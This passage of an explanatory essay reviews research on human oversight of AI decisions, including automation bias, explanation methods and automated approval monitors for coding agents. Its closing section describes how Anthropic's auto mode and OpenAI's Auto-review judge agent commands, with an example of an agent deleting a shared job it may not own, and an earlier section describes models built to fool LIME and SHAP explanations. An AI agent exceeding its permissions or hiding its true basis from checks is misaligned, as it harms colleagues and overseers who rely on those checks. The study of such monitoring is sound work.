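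These figures should not be taken as the miss rate of a working radiologist. The left-hand column shows results for people who saw a correct suggestion, not people reading alone, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice hurting. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also very high for a product in clinical use. Radiologists who see wrong suggestions less often might trust the tool more, though that trust might be justified.

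Some of the harm from an AI's wrong advice may come from seeing wrong advice at all, whatever its source. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy under either label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). If that holds generally, a second human reviewer who can see the first one's verdict is also more likely to make a mistake when that verdict is wrong.

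*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect among pathology experts. Twenty-eight of them estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice led an expert to abandon an estimate that had been right. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%. These rates cannot be compared directly with the mammography results, which cover only the images where the advice was wrong.

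The pathologists' estimates also show anchoring, the pull that a figure exerts on a judgment once a person has seen it. Researchers often measure it as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one. Averaging with a good, independent adviser is generally a sensible way to improve an estimate, but a poor way to catch errors. If the true figure was 40%, the pathologist's report now contains half of the AI's error.

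People also reject advice they should have taken, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. One group followed incorrect advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice significantly more often. The study could detect errors of commission but not of omission, so it probably understates automation bias. Still, overriding good decisions also does harm, and any estimate of the value of human review has to include that harm.

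### Whether adding a person improves the result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment gave results for people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the combination did better.

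| Combination compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The same, where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, creating something open-ended | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people usually did better with an AI's help, but the two together usually did worse than the better of them alone. One team included in the analysis used the same experimental design on different tasks. The AI scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, and the two together scored 69%. The AI also scored 73% at identifying birds, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also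 better at judging when to trust the AI.

This is a problem for human review because organisations have most reason to automate where the AI already outperforms their staff, and in those cases, having a person make the final decision tended to lower the score. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a loan officer or caseworker typically does.

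The analysis measured average performance, though, and a person who makes many small mistakes may still be worth having if she prevents one disaster. The researchers also identified the better performer from the results, but an organisation cannot always identify it in advance. The experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to performance in any particular job.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, extended the comparison to generative AI, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, screening and extraction for this update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each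 of three stages and had an agent from a different model family check more. They warn that models from different families may still make similar errors, so the newer figures deserve less confidence than so many effect sizes would normally justify.

### Reviewers of biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The team recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The team then trained models to predict how well each applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and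 strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

In one experiment, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from either a fair or a generic model, along with how much each characteristic contributed to the grade. The researchers paid the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. They also told those who saw the generic model's grades that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

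The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, and the fair model removed that preference. Those who used the generic model discriminated against women and Italians.

However, the professionals often overrode the models, partly to suit their own preferences about applicants. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. A reviewer who distrusts a system can evidently still absorb its bias if she doesn't override its unfair decisions.

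The payment may have worked against fairness. In the team's tests, the generic models predicted performance with roughly 91–92% accuracy, against 84.5% for the fair ones, so participants who wanted to earn more had a reason to accept the generic models' advice. Real employers create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines.

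### People and models in the same role

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared people and language models on the same job, whereas the earlier experiments put a person in charge of a machine's output. The job was to advise an investor who asked about an opportunity, in some cases already enthusiastic about it, and who argued with any warning. The twelve scenarios included six frauds, such as a fund that promised 40% a year with no volatility, along with ordinary funds and risky but legitimate products. Seven models took part in 3,360 conversations, and 1,201 American adults each advised on one scenario.

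People endorsed the frauds in 13–14% of their first answers, and the models never did. When the investor pushed back, between 16% and 26% of the people who had given a warning reported dropping it, depending on the type of fraud and the investor's opening message. The range for the models was 0–8%. The difference under pressure is less certain than the difference in first answers because people reported on their own behaviour, and a language model that graded their written answers found fewer dropped warnings.

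An enthusiastic opening did not significantly change the people's responses, so most of those who endorsed a fraud probably failed to recognise it rather than simply giving in. The models also varied. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, gave strong warnings at first but weakened them sharply when the investor objected.

The participants were members of the public with no professional licence at stake, and Powdthavee leaves open how trained advisers would do. The frauds also followed patterns that regulators have already described, which may favour a model trained on those descriptions. The models endorsed only 44% of the ordinary funds, while people endorsed 78%. The models hardly ever warned investors off those funds, so their low rate reflects withheld recommendations more than false alarms. Still, the study undermines one argument for keeping a person in the role, that a machine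 would be easier to persuade.

### Working conditions

Poor review often has causes an employer could remove. The most obvious is that reviewers lack authority. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

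Formal authority to override a system may not be enough either. The EDPS points out that reviewers hesitate to override a system in case it later proves right. Officers can partly blame the software for a mistake they made by following it, but not for one they made by overriding it. Police officers in Durham had the final decision on whether to detain suspects or send them to a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the risk scores of a tool called HART. This alone does not prove bias, since the scores may have been good, but it does suggest that a right to disagree can go largely unused.

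The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. An employer who requires a written reason for every override, but none for an approval, adds the same kind of extra work.

This reply fits Poland's overworked employment advisers well. It fits the testers in Anthropic's study less well, since the prompt gave them the power to refuse. It hardly fits the radiologists, who could give any rating they liked. Better conditions would probably improve review without making it reliable.

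### What improves review

Advocates for reviewers most readily ask for more time. Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit on half of the images. Under the limit, wrong AI advice led experts to abandon correct estimates no more often, but the resulting errors were larger because the experts relied more on the AI. More time might therefore make errors from automation bias smaller but not less frequent, though this evidence comes from one task and 28 people. Other research has found that people under time pressure sometimes rely on automation less.

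The evidence that expertise helps is more consistent. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as inexperienced ones, and experienced pathologists depended less on the AI. Neither result shows that a training course would have the same effect as years of practice. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. She recommended regular practice, either on a simulator or by running the process by hand for a short part of each shift. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

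Another measure is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that this reduces over-reliance. The reviewer can compare the AI's answer with her own and look again where they disagree. The pathologists had also judged each image unaided, but at least two weeks before, so they may not have remembered their answers.

Requiring an independent judgment adds work. Bainbridge cited a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. An organisation could limit the extra work by requiring an independent judgment only where a mistake would be serious.

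An organisation can address the rarity of real errors by adding known ones to the review queue and recording whether the reviewer catches them. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and the organisation adds 20 planted errors to every 1,000, the reviewer sees about 20 times as many errors as before and has a reason to keep looking. She can also find out immediately whether she caught each planted error, which would supply some of the feedback that the Joint Research Centre's participants said they lacked.

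Bainbridge advised against a version of this idea, artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because it would make the operator stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers after each test that the error was planted might avoid this, but they could still become suspicious of everything and reject more good outputs. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, a user who discovered that an AI had cited a non-existent article said that it "snapped me out of it". This is some indirect support for planting errors, though such alertness may fade once the system is right again. The tests also cover only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant, and the catch rate on crude errors would be a poor measure of how well reviewers catch silent defects.

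Employers can also be clearer about what they want reviewers to do. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for guidance on when to override the AI system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving them this guidance, along with data on each decision-maker's performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test either measure.

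A more thorough change is to give the person a different task from the machine's. A bank could leave the scoring to its model and ask the officer only whether the applicant's income figure is up to date and whether the file omits anything important, such as her months in hospital. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain the difference. Their 2024 analysis contained only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and the average gain in those was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

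## Whether explanations reduce the need for a reviewer

Advocates of explanation methods make three claims that are easy to confuse. Explanations could make human review faster, because the reviewer knows where to look. They could make it more accurate, because a bad reason reveals a bad decision. Or they could make it unnecessary, because a decision with good reasons needs no further check. Monperrus proposes that a person approve a summary of what the agents agreed instead of reading the code. This works only if the summary is quicker to read than the code and good enough to expose a mistake.

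Researchers have often measured how explanations affect accuracy but seldom how they affect speed. Even without experiments, there is reason to doubt that explanations make review unnecessary, because a person or system still has to judge whether the reasons given are good. The example of the refused loan shows what that judgment would require.

### What two explanations of the refusal leave out

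Suppose the bank uses a linear score, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. A typical applicant scores 100, and the cut-off is 75. An input's contribution is the number of points by which it moves an applicant's score away from the typical one (the figures are again invented):

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − typical value)

| Input | Typical applicant | Her file | Weight | Contribution |
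|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,800 | €2,100 | +5 per €100 | +15 |
| Monthly debt repayments | €200 | €600 | −10 per €100 | −40 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 2 | −10 each | −20 |

Her score is 100 + 15 − 40 − 20 = 55, and the bank refuses the loan. The contributions account for the whole difference between her score and the typical one, so they describe the calculation completely.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have given a rejected loan applicant the 20 points she lacked. She would have had them if her monthly repayments had been €200 lower, if her income had been €400 higher, or if she had missed no payments. All three explanations are true, and the bank chooses which one to send her.

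But the income on file is a year old. If she now earns €2,300 a month, her correct score is 65. The bank would still refuse her, but she would need to cut her repayments by only €100, half the amount given in the counterfactual. If she now earns €2,500, her correct score is 75 and she should have had the loan. In both cases the bank would have printed the same explanations, because its software works them out from the same wrong record. Her income even appears in the list of contributions as a factor in her favour, which gives an officer little reason to check it.

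Her payslip would reveal the error. She might also spot it if the bank printed the income figure it used as well as the points. The EDPS says an automated welfare system should pass a case to a person when, for example, income records conflict with declared income. Software can make that comparison without an explanation of the score.

The explanation correctly shows that the missed payments took 20 points off her score, but an officer cannot learn from it that she was in hospital, or whether the bank should make allowance for that.

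### Early experiments on accuracy

Explanations might still help an officer who has the payslip in hand. Several early experiments seemed to support this, since people who had an AI's answer and an explanation made better decisions than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone did better in these experiments than people did with its help, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

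Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either influential words highlighted in a review or a sentence or two supporting an answer to a logic question.

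On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%, people shown the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw its explanation scored 88%. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other tasks either. When the AI was wrong, explaining its chosen answer reduced accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions but improved it by 5% on the book reviews. Most people could judge the book reviews that the AI got wrong correctly by themselves, so they may have seen it make obvious mistakes and stopped trusting it.

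The researchers also tried highlights that a person had chosen, to see whether better explanations would help more. Participants tended to rate these highlights as more useful, but they did not make significantly better decisions with them.

The participants were online workers doing short tasks, but clinicians have shown a similar weakness. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians short patient descriptions and asked them to choose an antidepressant. In some cases the clinicians also saw a model's recommendation with one of several forms of explanation. A choice counted as accurate if it agreed with the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' accuracy. Accuracy fell significantly when clinicians saw a wrong recommendation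 with a limited but easily understood explanation, and the EDPS therefore cites the experiment when it disputes the assumption that explainable AI improves oversight.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) used explanations whose flaws were easier to spot. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, and they deliberately biased some of the AI models. One model, for instance, favoured pneumonia when a patient was 80 or older. Heat maps on the chest X-rays marked the areas that had most affected the model's output, so clinicians had some chance of noticing that those areas were irrelevant.

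Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. A biased model's predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, and the difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance. With an ordinary model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. A hospital could not rely on the heat maps to protect patients from a biased model.

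### Experiments with language models

These experiments mostly used highlighted words, heat maps or very short arguments as explanations. A language model can write a full paragraph of reasons, which ought to give a reviewer more to test.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 27 master's students worked on visual puzzles that involved inferring the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from a smaller model that specialised in these puzzles.

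The students were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer about 34% of the time, both before and after the explanation. With only 27 students, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a reviewer who grows more confident without becoming more accurate is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

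A larger experiment found that explanations helped people accept correct advice, but found no benefit in catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars, none of them professional dealers, to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a statistically insignificant difference.

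In terms of error rates, explanations lowered the false-alarm rate from about 30% to 25% and left the miss rate at about 60%. Applied to 1,000 cars, the rates give these numbers of mistakes:

| Arrangement | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| A person without explanations | 226 | 150 | 376 |
| A person with explanations | 190 | 156 | 346 |

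Reviewers who saw explanations made fewer mistakes because they rejected good advice less often. By the same logic, removing the reviewers would have reduced mistakes further. This favours automation for this task and these reviewers, but rejecting good advice and missing an error may have very different consequences. An organisation that keeps a reviewer mainly to catch errors would have gained nothing from these explanations.

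Mishra and colleagues also let some participants see separate assessments of each car, one based on the photographs and one on the written specifications. These participants rejected wrong advice in 35.8% of cases, compared with 41.9% for those who did not see the assessments. They were more likely to follow the advice when the two assessments agreed, although in this experiment agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. When the assessments conflicted, people did not change their decisions. An officer who sees two parts of a bank's system both recommend a refusal could easily make the same inference, that agreement makes the recommendation more reliable.

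In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned above a certain income. Participants saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI's prediction more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had none, and much of the increase across the explanation groups seemed to come from cases where the prediction was wrong. That last finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the result on accuracy.

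### Whether explanations save time

There is less evidence on speed. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, about three in ten of the participants who mentioned using explanations of reviews said the highlights helped them read faster, but the researchers did not test whether they did. On the logic questions, the explanations gave participants more text to read.

Marusich and colleagues found that people took much longer to respond after an extremely persuasive explanation, and the times varied widely. Timing started only when the whole explanation had appeared, so it left out any reading people did as the words arrived. The other explanations did not clearly slow people down, but there was no sign that any of them saved time.

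A reviewer can save time by reading the explanation instead of the file. The loan officer could go straight to the repayments, which counted most against the applicant, and skip the income. She would finish sooner but miss the error. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge a similar conflict. If reviewers keep their judgment independent by deciding before they see the AI's answer, the answer and its explanation cannot speed up their first reading.

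### When reasons are easier to check than answers

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people decide whether to examine an explanation partly based on the effort involved. They ran five studies in which a total of 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. An explanation could mark a route through the maze, and tracing that route is much faster than solving a hard maze from scratch.

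Such explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. They helped little when the maze was easy, since people could check the answer without them, or when the explanation took a lot of work to follow. Larger rewards for being right also made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in many earlier experiments because they did not make the answer easier to check. Highlighted words in a beer review fit this account, because a person still has to read the review to know whether the highlights are representative.

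Explanations may also have made answers easier to check for the logic questions in the 2026 work by Cohen and colleagues. Eighty students each answered ten LSAT questions, six of which the AI got right. Students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, students with the explanation found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answer.

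This is the strongest result in favour of explanations among these experiments, since people both accepted more good answers and corrected more bad ones. The result contrasts with that for the puzzles, where readers have to translate a written argument back into shapes. A logic question and an argument about it are both text, so a reader can compare them line by line. However, different models produced the explanations for the two tasks, and each group had only 20 students, so the difference in results may have another cause. Even with the explanation, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

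The expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used for LSAT questions did less well here, scoring 55.5%. For wrong answers, one of Bansal's team had written a supporting argument in the same style as the arguments for correct answers. A skilled defence of a wrong answer is hard to fault, whereas a model's own reasoning may contain a visible mistake.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with responses from a fictional language model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the response included links to sources. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so a reviewer cannot count on finding one.

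A bank could apply these findings by showing the recorded income beside its contribution to the model's output, with the date and a link to the payslip. The officer could then check the figure in seconds. A paragraph about the applicant's "overall financial position" would give her nothing specific to compare with the file.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

All of this assumes that the explanation describes the model correctly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that organisations should not risk relying on an incorrect explanation when the stakes are high.

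Rudin reasons that a separate explanation of a complex model cannot be right in every case. If it were, it would reproduce the model exactly, and the organisation could use the explanation in place of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a loan applicant cannot tell whether the explanation she receives is one of the wrong ones.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models make worse predictions. She argues that they often predict as well as complex ones when records have meaningful fields, such as income and debts, and analysts have prepared the data well. In such cases, she does not think organisations should assume they must trade accuracy for interpretability until they have seriously tried to build an interpretable model.

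Rudin's argument also applies to errors in the records. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, can draw on more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. With the bank's three inputs, the same error rate would leave a mistake in only about 3% of files. A loan officer can also check three entries against documents, but not 130.

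Interpretability does not guarantee that people will notice mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Only some of them could see the model's weights. The model used either two or eight inputs, and its predictions were the same in every version.

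People who could see the weights of a model with two inputs were better at predicting the price it would give an apartment, but they were not significantly better at following the model when that would have helped them. The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct those prices than people who could not.

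Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout of the apartments. When they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. People with a visible model also corrected mistakes better when they had made their own estimate first. Both the note and the initial estimate helped by giving people a reason to look at the apartment itself.

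These results weaken the case for giving the formula to an amateur who reviews one output at a time. They weaken Rudin's proposal less, because experts can inspect an interpretable model before anyone uses it. Bansal and colleagues mention a medical model that had learned to treat a history of asthma as lowering the risk of death from pneumonia. Medical experts could see this in the formula and recognise it as suspicious before a patient was harmed. But they were supervising the system, and this work would not reveal that one patient's record was out of date.

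Rudin's proposal is also a poor fit for the deleted branches. Nobody has a scorecard that can write code, so an organisation that wants a coding agent has to use a model that people cannot follow step by step.

### How to test faithfulness

For such models, researchers need other ways to check whether an explanation is faithful. A counterfactual about a prediction is the easiest to test. The bank can enter repayments of €400 instead of €600, rerun the model and see whether the applicant's score reaches 75.

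Heat maps and lists of important inputs need a different test. Researchers can cover the areas that a heat map marks as important, then cover random areas of the same size and compare the effects on the model's output. If the marked areas matter no more than the random ones, the map is a poor guide to the model. The test is less useful for maps like those of Cohen and colleagues, who covered one small square of a puzzle at a time and recorded how much the model's score for its chosen answer changed. Such maps should pass almost automatically because they were also made by covering parts of the image. The test also relies on unnatural inputs, and a model may react strangely to a picture with a black square in it or a loan file with no income.

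Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) devised another test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced an image model's learned values with random ones, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. A faithful heat map should then change completely. Some widely used methods still produced almost the same map, which suggests they were largely tracing the outlines in the image.

Researchers can also train a model to rely on a feature they choose, as Jabbour's team did when it biased its models, and check whether the explanation identifies that feature. They then know the right answer, but can test only the features they thought to build in.

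A developer who wants to mislead a reviewer can exploit these methods. LIME, which Bansal and colleagues used for their highlights, explains a prediction by making many altered copies of the input and recording how the output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that could detect these copies. On a set of German loan records, a model could use gender to classify real cases and a harmless rule for altered copies, so the explanations pointed to the harmless rule. This is a greater risk for a regulator relying on a vendor's software than for a bank that builds its own model.

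These tests apply to explanations of predictions. Written reasons are harder to test, and whether a chain of thought reflects what led to an answer is a separate problem. Kim and colleagues distinguish between reasons why an answer is correct and reasons why the model gave it. Language models' written explanations usually offer the first kind. That can be enough for a reader who can verify the argument herself, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it, but not for an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

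### Faithful explanations of wrong decisions

The bank's explanation for refusing her would pass any reasonable test of faithfulness. The contributions add up exactly, and the counterfactual holds when the bank reruns the model. But these tests only compare the explanation with the model, so they miss the mistake, which is in the bank's information about her income.

Software could catch that mistake by comparing the file with the applicant's payslip. If it did so reliably, an officer might no longer need to check the income, but the comparison, rather than the explanation, would have made her check unnecessary. Other errors have to be judged by different standards. A bank can find out whether its weights predict repayment by following the loans it has made, although it learns much less about the people it refused. Whether to excuse payments missed during a hospital stay depends on the bank's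 policy and on what its staff consider fair.

An explanation contributes more when the reason itself is unacceptable. If a faithful list showed that gender had taken ten points off her score, the bank would have grounds to reject the decision even if the score had been calculated correctly. However, human reviewers may not act on such information. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see when a model used gender and nationality, but they still followed its recommendations.

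An automated monitor could read the same list and block every refusal that gender had contributed to. It would depend on the explanation, and it would not get tired. But it would pass a model that used part-time work as a stand-in for gender, unless somebody had already decided that part-time work should count as one.

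## Automated approval of coding agents' actions

Coding agents are a clear case of software taking over a check that a person used to do. Until recently, an agent such as Claude Code waited for the developer to approve or refuse most commands. Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review now make most of those decisions instead. Both judge individual actions before they run, rather than reviewing the finished code.

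Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. Since release 2.1.283, it has been the default on every plan for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Developers who want to approve each command themselves now have to opt in.

### What developers did with the prompts

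Users approved 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, and 97% by August. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval is somewhat stronger evidence of it. People may reject a plan because they want something else, but they evidently read plans before answering.

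Many developers had also found ways to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% whose rules allow any shell command, and another 43% whose rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) similarly reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python".

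For these users the alternative to an automated monitor was often no review at all.

### One command through auto mode

In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a developer tells Claude Code to "cancel my job", meaning a long computation on a cluster of machines that a whole team shares. The agent looks up the running jobs, picks the one with the closest matching name, and issues a command to delete it, even though it may belong to someone else.

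Auto mode takes the command through these steps:

1. The fixed list of read-only tools does not cover a deletion, so the software turns to the developer's own rules. Narrow rules still apply, such as one that permits a code formatter. Auto mode sets aside broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review. Suppose that none of her remaining rules covers deleting a job.
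2. The exemption for edits inside the project folder does not apply either, because this command is not an edit.
3. An AI reviewer, which at launch was Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt, so it flags the deletion.
4. The same model looks at the same material again, but reasons before it answers. It compares the command with more than twenty blocking rules, one of which covers jobs that the agent did not create, and then with a short list of exceptions. Finally it considers whether the developer authorised the action. She never named a job, and whatever the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until she says otherwise. The reviewer should therefore block the command.
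5. The agent receives the refusal and the reason for it, and can look for a safer route, such as asking her which job she meant. If it reaches the limit on repeated blocks, the software turns to the developer, or ends the process when the agent is running unattended.

The reviewer does not see the list of jobs that the agent looked up. Anthropic withholds such output, as well as the agent's prose, because it might contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, showing the reviewer both made it worse at catching agents that overstepped. But without the list, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent invented the job number or who owns the job.

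An agent can also hand part of its work to a helper agent, which treats the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it. The reviewer therefore checks the instruction at the handover, when it can still tell whether the developer asked for it. It checks the helper's actions again before the results return to the first agent.

### The same command through Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. It needs no approval for ordinary actions inside the sandbox, but it must request approval for actions that reach beyond it, such as deleting a job on a computing cluster. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second Codex agent receives these requests instead of the developer, while the sandbox's limits stay the same.

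OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. It reads the developer's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the earlier commands and their output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, but rarely does. It might therefore notice in the list of jobs that this job belongs to a colleague. It also reads the agent's account of events and anything planted in the output, both of which Anthropic chose to withhold from its reviewer.

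If the reviewer refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result in another way. The agent must find a safer alternative or stop and ask. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

The developer can approve one retry of a refused action, but the automated reviewer also checks the retry. It takes her approval into account but may still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. Such a refusal reverses the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement, because the software makes the final decision unless she runs the command herself or changes the settings.

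### Results at launch

Anthropic launched auto mode with a reported false-alarm rate of 0.4%, based on 10,000 actions, and a miss rate of 17%, based on only 52 cases, of which auto mode missed about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30% (a 95% confidence interval).

The uncertainty is greater because Anthropic's 52 cases include only oversteps that an employee refused at the time or someone flagged afterwards, and so leave out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders, and auto mode missed 5.7% of them.

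For Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so no review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and the agent stopped to ask | 3 |

A developer who would have faced 720 prompts under manual approval faced three here. The proportions depend on the work and on how the organisation sets up its sandbox. The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approved actions the reviewer should have refused.

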